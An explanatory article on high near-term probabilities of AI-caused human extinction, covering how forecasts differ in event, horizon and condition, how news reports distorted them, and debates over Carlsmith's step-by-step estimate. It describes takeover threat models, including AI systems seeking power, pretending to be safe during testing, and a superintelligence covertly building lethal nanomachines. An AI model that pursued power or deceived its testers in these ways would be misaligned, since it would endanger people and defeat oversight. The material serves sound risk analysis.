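# High near-term probabilities of human extinction, and how they are formed and judged

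## What a forecast of sixty percent within fifteen years claims

An extinction forecast is an estimate of the probability that every human will be dead by some date. Almost all current forecasts with a high probability and a near date concern artificial intelligence, and most come from people who build AI systems or study their safety. They worry about superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a system would keep to the goals its makers intend, a problem researchers call alignment.

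These forecasts reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Within a day, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him. CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, quoted Hubinger as putting the probability that AI will kill all humans at ">10% within the next decade", though others put it much higher.

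Sixty percent within fifteen years is a round-number example of a high forecast, not any particular forecaster's estimate. Forecasters have given both higher and lower probabilities, over shorter and longer periods, and have often specified no period.

### Credence

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone whose credence in extinction by 2041 is 60% thinks it somewhat more likely than not, about as likely as drawing a red ball from a bag of six red balls and four white ones. The two cases are alike only in the degree of confidence, because nobody can repeat the next fifteen years and count the outcomes, as they could with draws from the bag. If humanity still exists in 2041, the forecaster can fairly reply that she gave survival a 40% chance.

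The definition doesn't require a method. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, has put the chance of catastrophe at 10–20%, and he told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes both the figure and the disclaimer. The two are compatible because a wild guess is still a credence if the person sincerely holds it.

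A forecaster's credences must still be consistent with one another. Extinction within fifteen years must be at least as likely as extinction within ten, because the longer period contains the shorter. A forecaster who gives more than 50% to extinction within ten years must therefore give more than 50% to extinction within fifteen. Likewise, extinction cannot be more likely than "extinction or loss of control". A forecaster who gives 60% to the combined outcome can give extinction at most 60%, and might consistently think it quite unlikely.

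### Event, horizon, condition and basis

The meaning of an extinction forecast depends on the event, the period within which it must happen (the horizon), what the forecaster assumes (the condition), and whether the number is the forecaster's own impression or already takes other people's views into account.

The event being forecast causes the most confusion, partly because these numbers are known as P(doom), informal notation for a person's credence in an AI-caused catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the term first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum of the rationalist community. It remained shorthand there and among AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists began to warn publicly of the dangers. "Doom" has never had a fixed meaning. Scribner notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse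 of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

Philosophers and forecasters distinguish extinction from disempowerment, in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. They also use the term existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The choice of outcome can change a probability severalfold. In 2026 Buck Shlegeris, who works on controlling untrustworthy AI at Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly accepted a guess by his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who expects about half of living people to die after a takeover and puts the chance of literal extinction in that case at about 25%. Multiplying 35% by 25% gives about a 9% chance of extinction, but this is too high as a ten-year figure because Greenblatt counts extinctions over the three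 centuries after the takeover.

The time horizon matters almost as much. Hinton's range of 10–20% now usually circulates without one, but 24sata's *Umjetna inteligencija predviđa budućnost. Dio scenarija je jako uznemirujuć* and a Croatian article that drew on the Guardian reported that he had earlier applied it to the next three decades. In September 2026 the BBC's *Newsnight* asked him about a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, and he called it "not an unreasonable estimate". *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, in International Business Times Australia, also reported that he had just said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." A reader who remembers only "10%" from both occasions will think his estimate has not changed, but 10% over thirty years implies roughly a third of the yearly risk of 10% over ten.

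Some horizons start from an event, so they have no calendar date. In a 2023 post, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, estimated a chance of about 50% that humanity will have irreversibly spoiled its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post he put the chance of an AI takeover at only about 20%, so the often-quoted 50% includes many disasters other than the takeover most people picture.

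A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. The clearest example comes from Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) wrote of "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. He later explained on X that the figure assumes somebody creates superintelligence, a condition the original sentence leaves out. The sentence also gives no date. A figure near 50% fits his mixed view of the AI companies' plans for alignment. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, "I think that could work", but then said the whole mixture of methods "just seems very dicey".

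The less likely a forecaster thinks the condition is, the more it lowers the overall probability. Suppose that AI can kill everyone only by way of superintelligence, and that a forecaster sees an 80% chance that somebody will build it within fifteen years. To reach 60% overall, she must see a 75% chance that superintelligence, once built, will cause extinction within the same fifteen years, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. With Irving's 50% instead of 75%, her overall forecast would be 40%, and it could not reach 60% even if she were certain that superintelligence was coming.

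Other forecasters assume a course of action. In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic published a warning on X, addressed to his loved ones, in which he gave a 50% chance that humanity would be dead or disempowered by 2030 if nobody slowed AI development down. Whether anyone will slow it down is an open question. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed, as the Czech technology site SMARTmania reported in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. A person could accept Jurkovic's 50% and still think the overall probability is much lower, because they expect governments or companies to slow development.

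The last of the four is the easiest to overlook. In June 2024, at a question-and-answer session with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, Hinton gave two numbers. His own impression was over 50%, but it fell to 10–20% once he allowed for the views of other people who had thought about the matter. Both are accurate quotations, and which one to use depends on the purpose. The lower figure is the right one for knowing what Hinton would act on. Pooling the forecasts of many experts requires each expert's own impression, because adjusted figures already include other experts' views and pooling them would count those views more than once. Few forecasters say whether they have adjusted their number for other people's views.

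### The statements side by side

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has long studied how to make advanced AI behave as intended. His estimate comes closest to the example of sixty percent within fifteen years. In October 2026, an interviewer asked him whether he saw more than a 50% chance that humans would not be around in ten years. He replied that, as things looked to him, it was "more than 50% that we don't have a decade". *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the exchange.

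The table sets his statement beside eight others. Most date from 2026. Amodei's and Kokotajlo's are from 2025, and Krueger's has no clear date.

| Forecaster | Number | Event | Horizon | Condition | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | "the next decade" | none stated | CBS News |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | a decade | none stated | International Business Times Australia |
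| Nate Soares | over 50% | humans no longer around | ten years | none stated | Gioino |
| David Krueger | 75% | "doom", not specified | not specified | not specified | podcast interview |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 50% | humanity dead or disempowered | by 2030 | no slowdown | his article on X |
| Geoffrey Irving | about 50% | "we all die" | none | somebody builds superintelligence | Irving and a post on X |
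| Paul Christiano | no number ("I expect") | permanent loss of control; "most people could die" | none | superintelligence without more robust alignment | Axios |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70–80% | "doom", not specified | not specified | not specified | video interview, 2025 |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | none stated | Axios |

These figures are probabilities of different claims, although International Business Times Australia described several of them, together with the near-certainty of Soares's co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky, as "different numbers on the same claim". Only Hubinger, Hinton and Soares give an unconditional probability that all humans will die within a definite number of years. Hubinger and Hinton put it at about 10%, and only Soares gives a figure anywhere near 60%.

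Krueger, a machine-learning professor who now runs a nonprofit called Evitable, and Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, both give figures higher than sixty percent. Neither figure has a time horizon, so neither gives a probability for the next fifteen years. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentile dates for the arrival of superintelligence were 2027 and 2195. A forecaster who leaves that much room for delay can consistently give a high probability of eventual doom and a lower one for any given fifteen years. Survey figures can also cover more than extinction. The median answer of 10% from AI researchers in a December 2024 survey, which SMARTmania cited, is for extinction and permanent severe disempowerment together.

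Christiano made two statements in the same week. The one in the table is conditional and concerns what follows if companies build superintelligence on current methods. In the other, which Chivers (2026) quoted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That statement has a vague time horizon and no number. "Meaningful" could be 5% or 40%, so any figure attributed to him for 2026 is made up.

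Soares's estimate is unconditional, so it has to allow for the chance that governments stop the race. He told his interviewer "I don't think it's inevitable" about the outcome he fears, and he spends his working life trying to prevent it. His probability of extinction if nobody stops the race should therefore be higher. The title of his 2025 book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim of that kind.

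### Annual equivalents

To compare forecasts with different horizons, it helps to turn each into an annual equivalent: the constant yearly risk that would add up to the stated probability over the horizon. Dividing 60% by fifteen gives 4%, which is too low, because humanity can only run the risk of a given year if it has survived all the earlier ones. If the yearly risk is r, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times. Set that equal to 1 − p, where p is the stated probability, and solve for r:

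r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

A 60% chance within fifteen years is equivalent to a constant risk of 5.9% a year. The bottom of Soares's range, 50% within ten years, comes to 6.7% a year, which is slightly more pessimistic and would reach about 65% in fifteen years. Ten percent within ten years is 1.05% a year. Hinton's older range of 10–20% over thirty years comes to 0.35–0.74% a year. Jurkovic's 50% is close to 16% a year if his deadline is the end of 2030 and nobody slows down, though his forecast also counts disempowerment.

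In life tables for countries such as the United States, yearly mortality reaches about 6% at around age eighty, somewhat earlier for men than for women. Someone who holds the sixty-percent forecast thus believes that a healthy ten-year-old faces roughly the same yearly risk of death from extinction alone as an eighty-year-old faces from all other causes. This added risk would about double the eighty-year-old's existing risk and far exceed all the child's other risks of death combined. Extinction would also kill everyone at once, so no insurer or family could spread the risk.

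The constant rate is a simplification, and no forecaster in the table appears to believe in one. Hubinger rates the risk from today's models as low, as Financial Express reported in *'AI could kill all humans'*, but he fears superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve their successors. On that view, the danger this year is well under 1.05%, and it climbs steeply if such systems arrive. It might later fall again, because a world that had survived the first few years of superintelligence could be fairly safe. Such a world could also have handed over control in a way that only becomes apparent later.

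Two forecasters can agree on 60% and disagree about when the danger will come. Suppose one expects a constant risk of 5.9% a year, while the other expects three safe years, then a two-year crisis with a 60% chance of killing everyone, then safety. At the start, the first forecaster puts the chance of extinction within five years at 26%, and the second puts it at 60%. If everyone is still alive after five years, the first sees a 46% chance of extinction in the remaining ten, and the second sees none. This difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do in 2031.

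### How reporting changes the claim

Coxon gave a date, the end of the decade, but no probability, while Hubinger gave a probability for the ten years to about September 2036. The posts appeared almost together and agreed with each other, and within days writers had combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date. On the minor site Auton AI News, the headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed the combined claim to Coxon, although the article itself gave Hubinger's decade correctly. Better-known newspapers made the same mistake. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), an opinion column about whether to bother with a pension, put the odds of humans still existing by 2030 at "almost 90 per cent" in the line below its headline. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* had "this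 decade" in its summary but "within the next decade" in its body.

Hubinger's own wording partly explains this, since "the next decade" can mean the coming ten years or the 2030s, and "this decade" sounds close to either. But the change more than doubles the annual risk. A 10% chance of extinction between early September 2026 and the end of 2030, a little over four years, is about 2.4% a year, compared with 1.05% a year if the same 10% is spread over ten years. Someone who held exactly 10% over ten years at a constant rate would give only about 4.4% to extinction by the end of 2030, and someone who expected the danger to rise, as Hubinger seems to, would give less.

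News reports also changed smaller details of the forecast. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, kept the ten years in the headline but changed "over 10%" to "10%". The article's short description left out the ten years and added "without proper safeguards", a condition that was not in Hubinger's post. CBS News gave the ten years in its first sentence but not in its headline. The headline also paired "more than 10% chance" with "could kill", which, taken literally, makes 10% the probability that AI will be able to kill everyone. Hubinger had used "could" in one sentence and given his number in the next, and almost every reader took the number as the probability that AI would kill everyone. The changes were avoidable, since Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept both "more than" and the ten years in a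 headline of ordinary length.

The Deccan Chronicle headline *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) omits Jurkovic's assumption that nobody slows down, so his warning about one course of action reads like an unconditional prediction. It also omits his words "or disempowered", though "risk to humanity" is vague enough to be accurate.

An older case concerns *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might develop, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025 with two endings. In one, an AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and nearly everyone dies within hours. In the other, developers slow down and people do well. Cityview's *We will all be dead by 2030* (2025), a column in an Iowa magazine, described both endings but took its headline from the first, adding that a "credentialed forecast" predicts it. *AI 2027* gives no probability for either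 ending. Kokotajlo gave his 70–80% estimate in a separate interview in April 2025, and even that estimate leaves at least a one-in-five chance of a different outcome.

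## Estimates built from an argument in steps

People who publish a high probability of catastrophe usually give only the number, but a few have also shown how they reached it. They divide the route to catastrophe into steps, judge how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, produced the best-known estimate of this kind, about 5% by 2070, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Nate Soares put his own numbers into Carlsmith's six steps in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* and arrived at 69%.

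### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith considers only the danger that AI systems will take power from humanity against its will. The systems that worry him outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and they understand what power over people would let them do. Power helps with almost any objective, so a capable planner with the wrong objectives would have a reason to gain and keep power. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence.

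His first premise is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build such systems. He gave it 65%, based on his own forecast of AI progress, and invited readers to substitute theirs. He gave 80% to the second premise, that there will be strong incentives to build them. The other 20% is for the possibility that more specialised tools, which don't plan or understand power, will do most of the useful work instead.

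The third premise is that aligned systems would be much harder to build than systems that would seek power once deployed but still look attractive enough to deploy. Carlsmith gave this 40%. Alignment could be hard because developers using current methods search for systems that behave well on some measure, without directly controlling or understanding what those systems are aiming at. But he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems before release. An AI could pretend to be safe, but he regarded that as a fairly specific behaviour that people would be watching for.

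The fourth premise is that some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith gave this 65%, because he expected careless developers to deploy first and others to follow for fear of falling behind. The fifth is that the damage grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. He gave this 40%, noting that a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and that the world might respond effectively once damage reached that level. He gave 95% to the last premise, that such a loss of power would be an existential catastrophe.

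Each number assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the probability of all six is their product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit one of the premises, such as one caused by systems someone built out of curiosity. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the steps. He was unsure of all these figures. His best guess moved between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood, and when he put optimistic and then pessimistic values into every step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

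Even the pessimistic values fall short of 60%. Six steps multiply to 60% only if they average about 92% each, while Carlsmith's average about 61%. If the technology were certain to arrive, making the first premise 100%, his other five numbers would still give only 8%, and they would have to average 90% to reach 60%. A forecast of extinction by 2041 also requires more than his conclusion does, because the whole chain would have to finish twenty-nine years earlier and end in extinction.

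### How superforecasters rated the same premises

Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to ask superforecasters about the premises. Superforecasters are people who have forecast accurately in tournaments on short-range questions. They first answered alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform and updated their answers in May 2023. Carlsmith published the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table compares them with his own numbers and those of Soares, who chose his quickly and to the nearest 5%.

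| Premise, assuming those above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible and affordable to build by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| Strong incentives to build | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Much harder to build safely | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| Nearly all of humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| An existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
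| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their medians imply a 42% chance that people will have both the means and the motive to build such systems and will find safe ones much harder to make, about twice his figure. But they were less worried about what would happen next. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, Carlsmith put the chance that humanity would go on to lose power altogether at 40%, and the superforecasters put it at 5%.

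Asked about the whole argument, they gave 1%, five times the product of their medians. The two figures can differ without anyone having made a mistake, because the median of a group's products need not equal the product of its medians. They also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that somebody builds AGI by 2070. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work.)

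Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat in response. The superforecasters' written arguments had not changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far their record on short-term questions carried over to long-term ones. He also thought the last premise was largely a question of ethics, on which forecasting skill gives no special authority. He is probably right about that, but replacing their 40% for that premise with his 95% raises the product of their medians only to 0.5%.

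Soares reached 69% by 2070 by giving at least 85% to every step. Nearly all of the gap between his total and Carlsmith's 5% comes from the middle three premises, to which Soares gave a combined 81% and Carlsmith 10%. The first premise, on timing, explains little of it, since replacing Carlsmith's 65% with Soares's 85% would raise Carlsmith's total only to 7%. Soares's total still works out at a little over 2% a year, well below the 5.9% a year of the sixty-percent forecast. His more recent statement, of more than 50% within ten years, is far more pessimistic about timing.

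### Catastrophe as the default

Carlsmith's calculation assumes that the world carries on as normal unless six things happen. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue for the opposite default in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say we should expect catastrophe if superintelligence is built with present methods, and that survival is the outcome that needs a special explanation.

Their argument begins with how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system's outputs improve, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can read the system's goals from the result. According to the argument, training a system to succeed at long and difficult tasks will make it pursue goals persistently, whether or not anyone intended that, and those goals will differ from the ones its makers had in mind. The main comparison is with evolution, which selected humans for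 passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception.

The next step in the argument is instrumental convergence. A system with almost any strange set of goals could achieve more of them with the energy and materials that humans use, and without humans who might switch it off or build a rival, so it could come into conflict with humans without hating them. Two further premises are that a superintelligence would win such a conflict and that engineers could not learn from losing one. Every method for controlling AI has to be developed on systems too weak to kill everyone, and then has to work the first time on one that can.

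In his earlier comments on Carlsmith, Soares described how the killing might happen. A superintelligence could design microscopic machines that spread undetected into every human bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. It could earn money online and hire people to do the laboratory work without meeting them. In his view, the limit on such a plan is the quality of the thinking behind it, and a superintelligence would think extremely well.

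The second part of the book tells a detailed story of extinction, but Yudkowsky and Soares state in *Resources for Part II* that it "isn't a prediction" and that the future could go many other ways. They are confident about the outcome but uncertain about the route and the date. They compare the situation to an ice cube in hot water, as recounted in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*, because anyone can predict that the ice will melt without being able to predict the path of each molecule.

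Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, that a forecaster should give several probabilities, one for each way society might respond, instead of a single number. A person may put the chance of doom at 80% because they think nothing can prevent it, or because they think people could prevent it but won't, and the second belief is a reason to act. They deny that Yudkowsky is 99.999% sure of the danger, and call that "an insane degree of confidence".

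### Objections to the default argument

A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, identified three questions the book does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Carlsmith and Soares had already argued over all three in their exchange about the 2021 report.

Judgments about how difficult alignment is depend heavily on the comparison with evolution. Carlsmith told Soares that evolution is weak evidence about what happens when somebody is intelligently trying to prevent a system from developing the wrong goals. Natural selection involved no such effort, whereas AI developers can check for problems and change the training when they find one. Soares allowed that this might help, but he expected it to take time and a mastery of the systems' inner workings, and the good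 behaviour would still have to survive the move from training to the real world. Carlsmith doubted that there would be one decisive move. Developers release systems in limited settings, watch what goes wrong and withdraw them, so they should gain relevant experience as they go.

Instrumental convergence has also drawn criticism. Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents with a wide range of goals will seek power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to such theorems and applies them to two examples, including one that Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen published in 2015. If Thorstad is right, the step from strange goals to a bid for power rests on informal reasoning. That reasoning may still be sound, and Carlsmith deliberately tried not to rely on mathematical models of goal-seeking, but it is hard to justify 99% confidence in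 a step that nobody has proved.

Soares's answer to the second question, whether the AI would win, relies on sudden gains in ability. He argued that a design for a microscopic machine that is 90% right does not have 90% of the effect. Carlsmith replied that aeroplanes also either fly or don't, but the first ones flew only hundreds of feet and took years to improve. If dangerous abilities arrive that gradually, he argued, other people will have strong AI systems to defend themselves with. He also found takeover stories harder to tell without nanotechnology, engineered diseases and unlimited hacking. Soares thought the case for such decisive advantages was nearly settled.

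The third question depends on warning shots, accidents serious enough to frighten people but not to end civilisation. Soares expects few of them, because he thinks an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would need to be only slightly more capable to kill everyone. He also expects humanity to waste any it gets. Covid-19 cost trillions, he wrote, and governments still had not banned the research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example "fairly compelling" but pointed to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which did far less damage and provoked a much stronger reaction against nuclear power. Carlsmith could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres if an AI killed fifty million people before anyone stopped it. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but thought it too unlikely to count on.

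None of these replies settles its question. Soares gives good reasons to take the pessimistic answers seriously, but Carlsmith's alternatives are also plausible, and the right answers depend on facts about systems that did not yet exist.

### The dispute over multiplying steps

Soares objected to Carlsmith's method as well as his numbers. He argued that people who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities and give each step something close to 50%. Six steps at 50% multiply to about 1.6%, and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected this habit.

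Yudkowsky had named the error the multiple-stage fallacy, and his example was an estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. Van Gelder (2016) explains in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* that the statistician Nate Silver divided Trump's path into six stages, gave him a 50% chance at each and arrived at 2%, but Trump won the nomination. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes Yudkowsky on three ways such calculations fail. Forecasters don't update enough when they assume the earlier stages have happened, they ignore other routes to the same result, and they favour middling probabilities.

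A simple example shows how much failing to update can matter. Suppose a forecaster thinks advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it's hard, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 95% chance of happening. If it's easy, each has a 30% chance. Before anything has happened, every step looks 62.5% likely, close to the average of Carlsmith's numbers, and multiplying the six probabilities gives 6%. But each step that happens makes it more likely that AI is hard to control, so the probability should rise to 79% for the second step, 89% for the third and 95% for the last. With these updates, the product is 37%.

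The error Soares and Yudkowsky identified is real and can be large, but it comes from using the wrong probabilities, since multiplying the right ones is valid by a theorem of probability. Kaufman, whose own estimate about cryonics Yudkowsky had called an egregious case of the fallacy, defended the method on practical grounds. Businesses routinely predict how many visitors to a website will buy something by estimating each stage and multiplying, and they do much better than by guessing the total. Carlsmith argued that some conclusions do require many things to happen. For example, the chance of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats you is tiny, and a forecaster who refuses to separate the parts will overlook this. *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* makes the same point about AI, that leaving a claim whole can hide how much it requires.

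The choice of steps is partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides much the same argument differently and includes a separate claim that some systems will know that they are AI and whether they are in training or deployment. A forecaster who adds such a step should raise the probabilities of the steps after it, so that the overall probability doesn't fall merely because the list is longer.

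One test of how far this error lowered Carlsmith's 5% is a shorter version of his argument with only three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. If having more steps had lowered the result, the shorter version should have come out higher. The test is weak, though, because he already knew his answer and was trying to keep his probabilities consistent. He also told Soares that he was thinking of raising the probability that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to humanity's total loss of power. Doubling it from 40% to 80% would bring the total to just over 10%.

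A survey by Alex Bates provides better evidence. For *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk about a similar series of steps, and also for the overall probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. The questions about the steps assumed that somebody invents AGI and set no deadline for the catastrophe. The average direct answer was 23.2%, while multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%. Among the 14 people who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Multiplication thus lowered the estimate by about a fifth in the whole group and a quarter among those 14. Correcting Carlsmith's 5% by the same proportions would raise it to 6% or 7%. Using the fivefold difference in the superforecasters' answers would raise it only to about 26%, so reaching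 Soares's 69% would require different beliefs about the steps themselves.

Another of Soares's complaints is harder to answer. Carlsmith requires a series of things to go wrong and assumes that humanity survives if any one of them doesn't. One could equally assume that survival requires a series of things to go right. In Soares's example, humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the alignment problem turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and handle it competently. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. The numbers weren't his own, but they show that the same moderate-sounding probabilities can produce optimism or pessimism, depending on whether it is catastrophe or survival that depends on every step happening.

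Carlsmith replied that survival doesn't need all three. For instance, a less competent research community might still solve an easy problem. A high forecast depends heavily on the chance of surviving without all three, which neither man estimated. If that chance is 40%, the probability of catastrophe in Soares's illustration falls from 77.5% to 46.5%. For the probability of catastrophe to be 60%, the chance has to be about 23%.

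In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland wrote that he thought the report should have examined how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how it might avoid catastrophe. Reaching such a state is a higher standard. If humanity gets to 2070 unharmed but still cannot control its AI systems, Carlsmith's calculation counts that as a success, even though the danger has only been postponed.

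Listing ways for things to go wrong has its own bias, as the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* suggests. Someone who lists six routes to disaster, treats them as independent and gives each a 15% chance will get a 62% chance that at least one happens. If the routes overlap, or if 15% was just the lowest number the person felt comfortable giving, the total will be much too high.

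Estimates near certainty deserve as much scrutiny as low ones. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complained that Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains "premises that aren't fully explained", and the three questions in Lawfare's review show how much confidence each step needs. Suppose a sympathetic reader gives each of the book's answers an 80% chance of being right, assuming the earlier ones are. The probability that all three are right is then 51%, assuming somebody builds superintelligence. For that probability to reach 95%, each answer would need a chance of more than 98%.

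Their best defence is that the three answers are linked, like the molecules in the ice cube, so that all are right or all are wrong. That would be a good reason not to treat the steps as independent. But people can be sure about the ice because they have seen ice melt countless times and have a well-tested theory of heat. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* uses this difference to argue that a theory cannot be checked in time if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about earlier systems. The same article acknowledges that Yudkowsky and Soares offer six lines of evidence from existing systems in their online appendix for the claim that AIs "steer in alien directions". Evidence of that kind bears mainly on whether AI systems acquire unintended goals, and much less on whether a superintelligence would win or how governments would respond to a warning.

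The book's defenders have also used the conjunction argument against its critics. *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that the philosopher William MacAskill's more hopeful view depends on several claims all being true, that it is hard to be more than 90% confident in all of them together, and that racing to build superintelligence must therefore carry at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that the book isn't arguing for a 10% chance of ruin. Doubts about each hopeful step are enough to justify serious concern, but they don't come close to showing that everyone will die.

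### Averaging over uncertainty

Disagreement about the probability of each step also affects the final estimate. Bates treated the spread of answers in his survey as a measure of uncertainty and used it to generate many artificial forecasts, following a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed for other questions. Most of these forecasts were low, because the product is high only when every probability in the chain is high. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, and his headline estimate was 1.6%.

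That figure is the geometric mean of the odds, found by converting each probability to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the appropriate root and converting the result back to a probability. Very low forecasts greatly reduce this kind of average. The ordinary average of the same results is 9.65%, about six times higher, and several readers of the essay argued that a person should use it for their overall credence.

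A simple example illustrates their reason. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall risk is 25%, the average of the two, because in the long run a quarter of such situations would end in disaster. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%. Someone relying on the 9% figure would turn down a bet that pays $80 if the event happens and costs $20 if it doesn't, although the bet gains $5 on average.

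The geometric mean has respectable arguments behind it as a way to combine the opinions of several equally informed forecasters, and Bates's data did come from people's opinions. He preferred it only weakly and cared more about the full range of results than about any single average. But he described the range in his essay as covering the different worlds we might live in. If it does, the ordinary average is the correct credence, and 1.6% is too low.

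The same 42 people's answers can therefore give 1.6%, 9.65%, 18.7% or 23.2%, depending on whether one averages the odds, averages the probabilities, multiplies the average probabilities of the steps, or asks them for the total directly. This criticism does not undermine Bates's wider point that a credence of 10% could mean that every plausible theory implies about 10%, or that most imply a probability near zero and a few imply over 50%. In the second case, research into which theory is right could change the number greatly.

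### Two breakdowns from 2023

Paul Christiano broke his estimate down by outcome in a 2023 post, the source of his often-quoted 50%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans will die within ten years of building powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity will have "irreversibly messed up our future" within the same period. If the 46% includes every future in which most people die, the remaining 26 percentage points cover futures in which most people are still alive after the ten years.

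These figures are hard to convert into a fifteen-year forecast. Christiano's ten-year period starts when somebody builds powerful AI, so it all falls within fifteen years only if that happens in the first five. His probability of everyone dying can't have been more than 20% and may have been much lower.

In the same year Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, said, "I got around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic." Yudkowsky and Soares, who quote both men, give only Bengio's overall figure. A figure of 20% could come from an 80% chance of dangerous AI and a 25% chance that it leads to disaster, or from a 25% chance of dangerous AI and an 80% chance that it leads to disaster. If dangerous AI arrived, the estimate would rise to 25% in the first case and 80% in the second.

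## Estimates built from AI progress and observed AI behaviour

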